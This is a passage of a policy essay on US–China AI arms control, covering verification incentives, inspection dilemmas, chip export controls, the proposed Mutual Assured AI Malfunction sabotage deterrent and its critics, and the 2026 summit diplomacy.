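In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a state that secretly races gets 5 instead of 4, so G is 1. If its rival catches it and races as well, it gets 2 instead of 4, so L is 2. Restraint is then the better choice if the chance of detection is above 1/3, so inspectors could deter violations even if they would miss most of them. But if a secret lead were worth 20, G would be 16 and the chance of detection would have to exceed about 89%.

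A treaty's designers can change G as well as d. Coe and Vaynman (2019) observe in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a ban, because a few hidden bombs matter less when the other side has a hundred. Similarly, a few hidden chips would matter less under a limit that let both countries keep strong models than under one that stopped nearly all development.

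The penalty for cheating, L, depends on what the other side does after it finds a violation. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that Washington is typically reluctant to call out cheating or act on it, because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If a violator expects only a protest, L is close to zero and even excellent inspectors won't deter it. Punishment also has to come before the violator gains a decisive advantage, because after that it may never face the penalty.

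Faster training would also make a treaty harder to police, even if nobody became better at hiding, because inspectors would have less time to find a secret project. Suppose they have a 10% chance of finding it each month, independent of earlier months. They then have a 72% chance of finding a project that takes a year, but only a 27% chance if it takes three months. If the threshold for deterrence is a 1/3 chance of detection, the same inspectors would deter the longer project but not the shorter one.

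False alarms raise the required chance of detection further, because a state may be punished even if it complies. If a compliant state had a 10% chance of losing L, the required chance of detection in the example would rise from 33% to 40%.

### Why states refuse inspectors

States could detect cheating by letting inspectors in, but inspectors also learn things that would help an attacker. Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections revealed only whether each side was complying, two states could always find a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat.

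Inspections must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather use what it has learned than keep the agreement. Suppose deterrence requires at least a 1/3 chance of detecting a violation, but the most intrusive inspections a state can safely allow provide only a 1/4 chance. The two states will not agree, even if both are sincere.

Coe and Vaynman's most striking example is Iraq before 2003. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to have Saddam Hussein overthrown, and the CIA had placed its people in earlier inspection teams. Inspectors had to search Saddam's palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived there. The same office was responsible for hiding the weapons programmes and for keeping him safe.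 In recordings of his meetings, officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime.

Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Baker and colleagues suggest that states can presume guilt when another state refuses an inspection, but this case shows that the presumption is justified only if the inspection is safe to accept. China might refuse to let Americans into a data centre because it is hiding a training run, or because it reasonably fears spies.

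The same trade-off between verifying an agreement and keeping military secrets appears in very different negotiations. Between the world wars, Britain accepted limits on large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards. It opposed inspections of its other forces, partly because they would have shown France how little Britain had to back its promise of protection. In the 1980s American officials proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites "anytime, anywhere", then realised they could not accept the same inspections at home.

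Critics could object that domestic politics explains these failures just as well, since politicians hostile to arms control always ask for more inspection than a rival will allow. Coe and Vaynman reply that such demands are hard to meet because inspections reveal so much. The documents they cite support this better for the democracies than for the Soviet Union, whose internal discussions are less accessible. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman's 2026 book argues that domestic politics can also sometimes make arms control possible, through the uncertainty caused by a change of leader or by social unrest.

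Coe and Vaynman suggest that a trusted third party could inspect and report only whether a state complies, although either side might suspect the other of infiltrating it. Better satellites and sensors would also reduce the need for inspectors. Coe and Vaynman expect open societies to find agreement easier, because they have fewer secrets for inspectors to discover. Inspection would therefore threaten Beijing more than Washington. The difference may be smaller for AI, because the American companies that lead the field have the most valuable models to steal.

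### Civilian and military uses

Some technologies make this trade-off much harsher than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) studied 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry them. For each, they asked how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armies and the civilian economy use it. Inspectors need more access when military and civilian uses look alike, and that access reveals more secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely used.

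| | Few uses | Uses everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Long-range missiles since 1970: treaties with various kinds of monitoring | Warships, aircraft: treaties with limited inspection or none |
| Military use hard to recognise | Nuclear technology: treaties with intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970: almost no treaties |

States can agree to limit a technology even when it has civilian uses, as they have with nuclear technology. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside to see which it is doing. States let them in because inspectors learn little there about the rest of a country's armed forces.

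Satellites show how arms control gets harder as a technology spreads. In the late 1950s satellites did only a few jobs, and American intelligence could usually tell what Soviet ones were for. By the late 1970s the same spacecraft could repair a satellite or sabotage it, and both armed forces and businesses relied on satellites for much more. When the two countries discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked that it cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, and could not work out how to prove that the shuttle wasn't a weapon.

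Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into a "dead zone" for arms control and describe the obstacles to controlling it as insurmountable. Military AI will probably look like civilian AI from outside, so inspectors would have to examine how the systems work. But AI will be part of so many weapons and products that states will fear even limited access reveals too much.

That is a strong argument against a treaty that would ban military AI and permit civilian AI. It is weaker against a limit on all very large training runs, because inspectors would need to know only how much computing a data centre does, not what the result is for. The argument is also an extrapolation, since AI is not one of the 24 technologies. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the interwar powers, which could have banned all motor vehicles to avoid having to tell lorries from military transport, but would have lost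 the whole civilian motor industry. A general limit on training would sacrifice less, but it would still deny both countries some of the medicines, software and profits they hope to get from AI.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states could restrict how others use AI rather than whether they possess it. Nobody would have to open a data centre to inspectors, but the other side could respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

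## Chip export controls and threats of sabotage

A government that can't reach an agreement with a rival, or wouldn't trust one, may try to hold the rival back. The United States has done this to China since October 2022 by restricting exports of AI chips. Some American strategists have described a harsher method, in which each power threatens to disable any AI project that would let the other dominate it.

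### From a ban to licensed sales

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, issued two rules on chips for China. BIS later said the rules were meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage".

The original export rules judged a chip partly by how fast it exchanged data with other chips, so a manufacturer could slow that connection and still sell a chip that calculated quickly. In October 2023 BIS switched to performance density, which relates a chip's computing power to its area, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. It also extended licensing requirements to 43 countries to stop chips from reaching China through intermediaries. In December 2024 it added controls on the fast memory that AI chips need. According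 to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the December rules aim to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry.

The Biden administration's last step was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which required licences worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

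In December 2025 President Trump let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is a generation behind Nvidia's best, but Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs* (2026) rates it about six times as powerful as the H20, which Nvidia had weakened to satisfy earlier rules. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the terms the US Bureau of Industry and Security set in January 2026. Shipments to China could not exceed half of what Nvidia sold for use in the United States, an independent US laboratory had to test the chips, and chips passing through the United States on their way to China faced a 25% tariff.

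Beijing then became the main obstacle. In January it allowed ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy a total of more than 400,000 H200s. By May Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, but they had pulled back after guidance from Beijing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Chinese officials reportedly worried that the chips might contain hidden vulnerabilities. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the US official responsible for export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent got their first deliveries in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James,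 2026).

Sales rose sharply but briefly in the autumn. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping them, but gave no reason. Financial Express cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. That number seems too high for Nvidia's sales, which would work out at only $4,000 per chip, a fraction of the normal price. The 600,000 may include chips that Nvidia had not yet recorded as sold, or the estimate may be wrong. Several of China's largest internet companies had each received only about 10,000.

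### The rule on rented chips

A Chinese company that can't import chips can rent them abroad. In January 2025 the chip analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance was a top customer of American cloud companies, including Oracle and Google. He also said Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that much of it was for Chinese companies.

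BIS acted against this practice on 16 November 2026. Its new rule requires a licence when a supplier knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The same applies to companies from Macau and from countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule also covers access through intermediaries, and it can apply to chips already installed if their owner later rents them to such customers.

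The unit is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 16,000. The limit is therefore 750 H100s, and the Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure. At 40% of full speed, 750 H100s would need more than a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The limit is therefore high enough for small customers but too low for a company that wants to train a leading model.

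The limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones, so a company could apparently still rent smaller amounts from many unconnected sites. This would help little with training, because the chips must constantly exchange results, but it might be enough to run a finished model for customers.

The rule also requires a licence for any shipment of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Recipients with headquarters in the United States are exempt but must report every month, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An American cloud company can therefore build in Malaysia without this licence, but a Malaysian competitor needs one. Neither can rent more than the limit to ByteDance without permission. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud*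 (2026), shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence unless they involve only preapproved companies.

### How well the controls work

China has only about a tenth of the world's AI compute, but export controls don't explain the whole gap with the United States, because American companies have also spent far more. Chinese companies' workarounds are better evidence that the controls constrain them, since few would rent chips abroad, or fly engineers and hard drives to Malaysia, if they could get the same chips at home.

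Smuggling makes estimates of China's compute less certain because smugglers leave few records. BIS chose its five countries because of the smuggling risk, and *The Vanguard USA* reports that Malaysia will require data centres to disclose their chip imports and power use. If these measures work, the estimates should improve.

The controls have also given Chinese chipmakers a protected market. China's government supports Huawei, Cambricon and two newly listed companies, MetaX and Moore Threads, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports*. James reported that by August 2026, Chinese-made chips dominated the domestic market. But Huawei's output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's, so the controls have changed who supplies China more than they have helped it make enough chips for itself.

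### China's restrictions on minerals

China has responded by restricting exports of metals that chipmakers and weapons makers need. It began to control exports of gallium and germanium in August 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S*. In December 2024, after Washington extended its chip rules, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. China makes 99% of the world's primary gallium, according to an official American estimate in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), and mines 36% of the world's antimony.

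The trade war of 2025 showed how much leverage export controls gave China. It restricted seven rare earths in April and more in October, and the pressure helped make Washington back down. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China suspended its ban on critical mineral exports and its October restrictions for a year. In November 2026 it extended the pause on the rare-earth measures to 10 January 2027 and the pause on the ban to 27 January. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, pointed out in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that exporters still need licences and still may not supply the US military. Beijing can therefore tighten supply again without writing new rules.

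China extended the second pause after the Trump–Xi summit in Shenzhen, even though BIS had issued its rule on rented chips days before the meeting. China's commerce ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two presidents and warned of countermeasures if Washington went ahead with it.

### Whether the controls give Washington leverage

Washington could offer to relax the controls in return for limits on Chinese AI. The November protest suggests that Beijing still wants access to foreign chips, and the minerals dispute shows that supply restrictions can lead the two governments to a deal.

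A restriction gives leverage only if the other side can end it by changing its behaviour. If export controls harm China equally whether it races to develop AI or holds back, they give it no reason to prefer restraint. None of the published conditions for H200 sales required China to limit its AI development. The US government asked for a share of the revenue and for assurances about testing, buyers and supplies for American customers.

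Beijing's treatment of the H200 also suggests that the offer is losing value. It let only a small number of the chips into the mainland, although Chinese companies wanted more, and encouraged those companies to buy domestic chips. A government that puts independence from foreign suppliers ahead of computing power today will not concede much for permission to import. However, Beijing's restrictions may themselves be a bargaining tactic, and 600,000 chips would be valuable to a country so short of compute.

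The controls could also make a future agreement harder to verify. TSMC makes nearly all of Nvidia's chips, so companies outside China have records of how many exist. If China built its own supply chain, only China would have records of the chips it produced. This has hardly happened yet, because Huawei still depends on foreign memory, but each year of controls gives China more reason to complete its own supply chain.

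Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad are the best bargaining tool Washington has. Foreign inspectors could count a chip in Malaysia, and its owner can end the rental if an agreement breaks down, whereas nobody can take back a chip already in China. The November rule could support such a bargain, since BIS will decide on licences case by case. If BIS refuses every licence, Chinese companies will depend even more on chips in China, which outsiders can neither count nor withdraw.

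Chip export controls probably still give Washington some leverage, but that leverage shrinks as Chinese chipmakers improve. Washington has not yet used it to seek limits on AI.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Export controls can slow a rival, but they can't stop a project that already has its chips. The threat of sabotage might stop one. This idea comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that a state that bids for dominance through AI must already expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and that this expectation can make it hold back. It calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the "mutual assured destruction" (MAD) of the nuclear age.

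The argument for MAIM starts from the idea that no great power could tolerate a rival's superintelligence. If the rival controlled it, the rival might overpower everyone else, and if the rival lost control of it, everyone might die. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that control would bring such dominance, since the leader would also have to reduce the harm from nuclear retaliation to a bearable level, which is technically very demanding. But MAIM depends only on other governments fearing for their survival, and the paper accepts that they might do so anyway and be tempted to start a preventive war.

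It also requires that a state can detect a rival's bid for dominance. The warning sign would be what Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research that produces better AI systems. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that matches the best human researchers and works 100 times as fast. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. They expect spies to notice such a project because it would need enormous data centres and AI companies guard their secrets poorly.

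The state must then be able to disable the project. The paper describes increasingly serious measures, from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities. Its example of covert sabotage is Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment programme. The paper argues that defence would be much harder than sabotage. A data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and hackers and disloyal employees could still get at it.

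Finally, the rival has to believe the threat. Under the proposal, each side's readiness to attack would be common knowledge, so that neither starts a dangerous project by miscalculation. But *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States commit itself to specific responses, such as sanctions, if anyone steals or sabotages its AI. A more convincing commitment would make Americans less likely to believe a Chinese threat to disable an American project.

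Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang don't expect the balance to last without effort, so they recommend building data centres far from cities, agreeing not to fortify them, and using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. Their model is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the two superpowers limited their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

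The resemblance in name hides large differences.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What provokes a response | An attack | Progress on a project |
| What the response does | Punishes the attacker | Stops the project before it succeeds |
| What a state must protect | Enough weapons to strike back | Its ability to reach the rival's project |
| What keeps the balance | Weapons that survive a first strike | AI projects that do not survive one |

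*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows with a formula why weapons that survive matter so much. Suppose a first strike destroys the other side's arsenal with probability π. Success is worth V to the attacker, failure brings retaliation that costs D, and the strike itself costs I. Attacking pays only if

V > (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

Suppose I is 1 and D is 1,000. A strike with a 90% chance of success is worthwhile if victory is worth more than about 112. If the chance is 10%, victory must be worth more than 9,010. Missiles hidden in submarines deter a strike by making π, its chance of success, small.

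In the paper's model of a race to AGI, the winner dominates the loser so completely that it need not fear retaliation. The loser also suffers the disaster if the winner's AI goes wrong, so a state cannot protect itself from either outcome by staying out of the race.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that critics judge MAIM by the wrong standard. They say it works by pre-emption, like American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, so it needs neither a secure second strike nor certainty about who carried out an attack. They also argue that MAIM has to achieve less than nuclear deterrence, since it only has to prevent a dangerous leap for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

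### Objections and replies

In a RAND Corporation commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as saying that a state that halts its AI programme loses essentially as much as a state whose rival destroys it, because both lose the programme. For example, if sabotage would cost a state only what it has spent, and success would be worth ten times as much, the state should carry on unless the chance of successful sabotage is above 10/11, or about 91%.

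Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM could help even against a determined racer. The racer would have to spend heavily on protection, and threats against the riskiest methods could push it towards safer ones. That is plausible, but it is a more modest claim than the original claim of a stalemate. They also doubt that any state would persist against such resistance. Whether one would depends on how far its rival would escalate, since a wider war would threaten more than the racer's AI programme.

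#### Seeing the threat in time

Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that governments would watch the wrong things. China might stockpile chips for a national cloud service, and Washington might attack because it mistook this for a rush to build superintelligence. Or American spies might count the chips correctly but miss a better algorithm. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior officials of the outgoing and incoming US administrations. Arnold adds that spying on a project to judge its progress looks much like spying to steal its results.

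Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act, and that inspections would provide more information. But the rival could not distinguish automated research from ordinary business by satellite, because both can use the same chips. It would need people or software inside the project.

There is also no obvious point at which to act. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that everyone can recognise a nuclear launch, whereas AI could advance in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the recursion as a red line and add that red lines need not be exact. American generals, for example, have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how destructive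 it would have to be. This comparison only partly supports their proposal. A government would know at once that its power grid had failed, but companies will probably hand research over to AI gradually, and a rival could argue for months about whether they had crossed the line.

#### Hitting enough of the right targets

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, says that neither country could strike the hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that a state could rebuild its data centres, move a training run elsewhere or spread it over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that leading projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large to hide, and that powerful states could block the supply of that hardware for months or years. Export controls would then be part of the sabotage,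 and the United States would be in the stronger position.

A state that is behind and has gained access to a rival's project would probably rather copy the model than destroy it. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal a leading American model if it wanted to, which would keep it from falling far behind. *Superintelligence Strategy* counts the theft of weights as covert sabotage because it also removes the leader's advantage.

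#### Escalation and the temptation to strike early

Sabotage could itself start a war. Wildeford and Delaney note that US nuclear policy in 2018 allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might decide that American dominance was a smaller danger than nuclear retaliation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage covertly, missiles would be the only remaining threat, and the balance would become dangerously unstable.

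Arnold describes how two frightened governments could each decide to attack first because each expects the other to strike if it believes superintelligence is near. Both would be like Fearon's declining state, except that the decline could come within weeks. The leader also has a reason to hurry, because superintelligence may let it block any attack. The RAND critics warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

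Hendrycks and Khoja say that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing its rivals' models. They are right that the temptation would exist anyway. But under a policy of sabotage, a state that wanted to be ready at short notice would probably have to break into its rival's systems long before any crisis. If the rival discovered the intrusion, it might prepare for war.

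Their better answer is that agreed escalation ladders, inspections and constant communication would make mistakes less likely. But these additions would make MAIM a partly negotiated arrangement, which would face the same fear of inspectors that has blocked other agreements. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that its more stable forms include verification. MAIM is more convincing as a warning about what frightened governments might do than as a substitute for their consent.

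#### Protecting data centres instead

Mazarr proposes almost the reverse. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, stay roughly level in AI, and protect their data centres by hiding, dispersing and hardening them. He thinks this comes closer to what kept the nuclear peace, because each side could survive an attack and retaliate. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want a more resilient American AI industry that could deter conflict.

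By MAIM's logic, a fortified data centre may be the clearest sign that a state is about to bid for dominance. Whether that is right depends largely on how suddenly superintelligence could arrive. Mazarr expects many small steps, with uneven gains across fields and no single moment that gives one country everything. In that case, neither country has much to fear from the other's well-protected computers. But if automated research could turn a lead of a few months into permanent dominance, a project that nobody could stop would be the most frightening thing a rival could build. Mazarr observes that neither the American nor the Chinese government yet behaves as if it expects such a moment. American officials assume they can stay ahead, and most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual contest.

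## What the United States, China and Russia have said and agreed

The United States and China have agreed in writing on only a few sentences about AI, and none of them are legally binding. Both countries issued a joint statement with Russia in November 2026, but it did not mention AI. Much of the rest of the record is what officials said after meetings, and their accounts don't always match.

### Bletchley and Geneva

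Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It invited China, over the objections of some British politicians, but not Russia. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. They promised to study the dangers together but accepted no limits. On the second day a smaller group of governments and companies, without China, agreed that governments would help test new models before release.

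Two weeks later Presidents Biden and Xi met in California and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. The talks took place in Geneva on a single day, 14 May 2024. The United States sent technology officials from the White House and the State Department, while the diplomat responsible for North America led the Chinese delegation. The two sides issued separate summaries instead of a joint statement. The Americans had raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese had protested against American restrictions, and neither side was likely to act on the other's complaint.

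The United States and China held no second round of talks before Biden left office in January 2025. Biden and Xi promised to keep nuclear decisions under human control at a separate meeting in Peru, six months after the Geneva talks.

China did not sign every multilateral text either. It attended the follow-up summit in Seoul, a week after Geneva, but did not sign the ministers' statement. Zhipu AI, the Chinese company that later released GLM-5.2, did join the developers' voluntary safety commitments there.

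### Rival plans in 2025

At the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, China signed the final statement and the United States refused. The new Trump administration thought international rules would mainly slow American companies down. In July the two governments published competing plans three days apart.

The US AI Action Plan aimed to sell allies complete American AI systems, from chips to software, and to counter Chinese influence in international standards bodies. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan gave the UN the main role in governing AI and offered developing countries help with computing power and training. Premier Li Qiang also proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. In September Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI.

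The plans had more in common on testing. The American plan directed CAISI to evaluate leading models for national security risks, and the Chinese plan called for risk testing and for countries to share information about threats. The two governments started from roughly this overlap when they began talking again in 2026.

### The Beijing summit of May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The following Tuesday Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said the presidents had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and their governments would begin a formal dialogue, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. This was only a promise to talk, while Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) had set a higher standard, which was whether the two countries could move from a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation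 that later meetings would confirm and extend.

The mood was not especially cooperative. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists American grievances at the time, including Kratsios's accusation in a memo that Chinese entities were running "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists consulted by Stanford's DigiChina project were unsure how promising the new channels were.

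In July Reuters reported that the talks would take place in September, before Xi's visit to Washington. Chinese state media and commentators took this as a sign of American weakness, according to Asia Times (2026). They said Washington wanted talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining an advantage, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July. The dates don't fit this explanation well, because the presidents had agreed to the dialogue two months before the conference.

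### The Washington summit and its two texts

The first session took place in New York on 20 September 2026, as part of trade talks. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side, accompanied by the trade representative, Jamieson Greer. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in only one sentence, at the end of an account of economic matters. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, called the session the two countries' first AI dialogue, although it was only the first under Trump.

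Talks on AI had thus moved from diplomats and technology officials to the people who negotiate tariffs. This helps because Bessent and He meet often and can make bargains. Bessent's department helped to write the November rule on rented chips, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, so the leading American in the talks also has a say over something Beijing badly wants changed. But neither man is a specialist in AI, and it has to compete with farm exports and rare earths on their agenda.

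Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. The White House released its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit late on the 25th, and Xinhua, China's official news agency, published Beijing's list of results the next day in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The two texts differ, although the governments had clearly worked from the same draft.

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
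|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| Agreement to use the term "super intelligence" | Yes | Not mentioned |
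| Three-way arms control talks with Russia | Trump argued for them | Not mentioned |

Both governments wrote of the "next" exchange, so both seem to count New York as the first. The American wording on the date, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), is slightly looser than the Chinese. Neither text defines an incident or specifies what one side would tell the other. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out this gap at once in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

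The White House and Beijing also differ over what to call the technology. Trump had told the UN General Assembly that week that all US government documents would call it "super intelligence", because the word "artificial" made it sound fake. After dinner with Xi, he wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new name, according to *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026), and the White House announced that the two countries had agreed to use it. Beijing's list uses "AI" throughout. Xi may only have been polite, and the White House may have taken that as agreement.

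This hardly matters for now, since both governments know what they are discussing, but it could matter in a binding agreement. If "SI" meant superintelligence in the researchers' sense, a duty to report "SI incidents" would not cover an ordinary AI agent that breaks into a hospital's computers. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump said after the next summit that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition.

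CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthrough in Washington, though analysts valued the new working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating.

### What happened in Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the presidents' next meeting, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, to "advance" the new dialogue. He also expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). An exchange on testing would have been the two governments' first joint technical work on advanced AI under Trump.

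It is unclear whether the promised round of talks on AI took place. Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) records opening remarks about Iran, oil shipments and American farmers. Neither government appears to have published a date, an agenda or a list of participants for a separate session on AI. Officials may have met without announcing it, or both governments may count the presidents' conversation as the promised round. If they do, nobody has shown that an expert from either side attended.

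The accounts of what the presidents agreed are equally thin, and none includes a list of rules. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" the next day, back in Washington, according to *Bessent*, a report for The Epoch Times (Frudd, 2026). BigGo Finance, a news aggregator, reports "minimum guardrails" instead. Trump also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together.

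The only specific claim came from Bessent, who told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and not to let AI take major military action on its own. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also mentions "other safeguards" but doesn't name any. The Chinese account is more general. Xi told Trump that their countries should cooperate to prevent security risks from AI and keep the technology "under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), which cites Xinhua. This statement is Xi's proposal and doesn't record any agreement by Trump. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that, as of 28 November, neither side had explained how the military understanding would work.

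"Guardrails" therefore probably meant this one principle and an intention to discuss more. Even so, Trump had changed his tone. According to ABC Color's *China y EEUU alcanzan acuerdo sobre carbón y establecen canal de diálogo* (2026), he said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, and wrote that the technology should stay just as it was.

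As of early December, the presidents' next chance to put something in writing was the G20 summit in Miami in the middle of that month.

### The statement with Russia

Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on the same day, and the three issued a short "Declaration toward Peace". Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) gives its four points. The presidents want to reform the UN, plan for their countries to produce more refined fuel, and hold that international courts must respect the immunity of state officials. They also reaffirm that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

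That sentence about nuclear war goes back to Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985. The three governments repeated it with Britain and France in January 2022, a few weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. The promise of a dialogue is newer, but it has no timetable. According to Lotz (2026), in *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*, Trump's stated goal for the meeting was denuclearisation. The declaration contains no reductions. China has always refused three-way talks on cutting arsenals, arguing that its own is much smaller than those of the other two countries.

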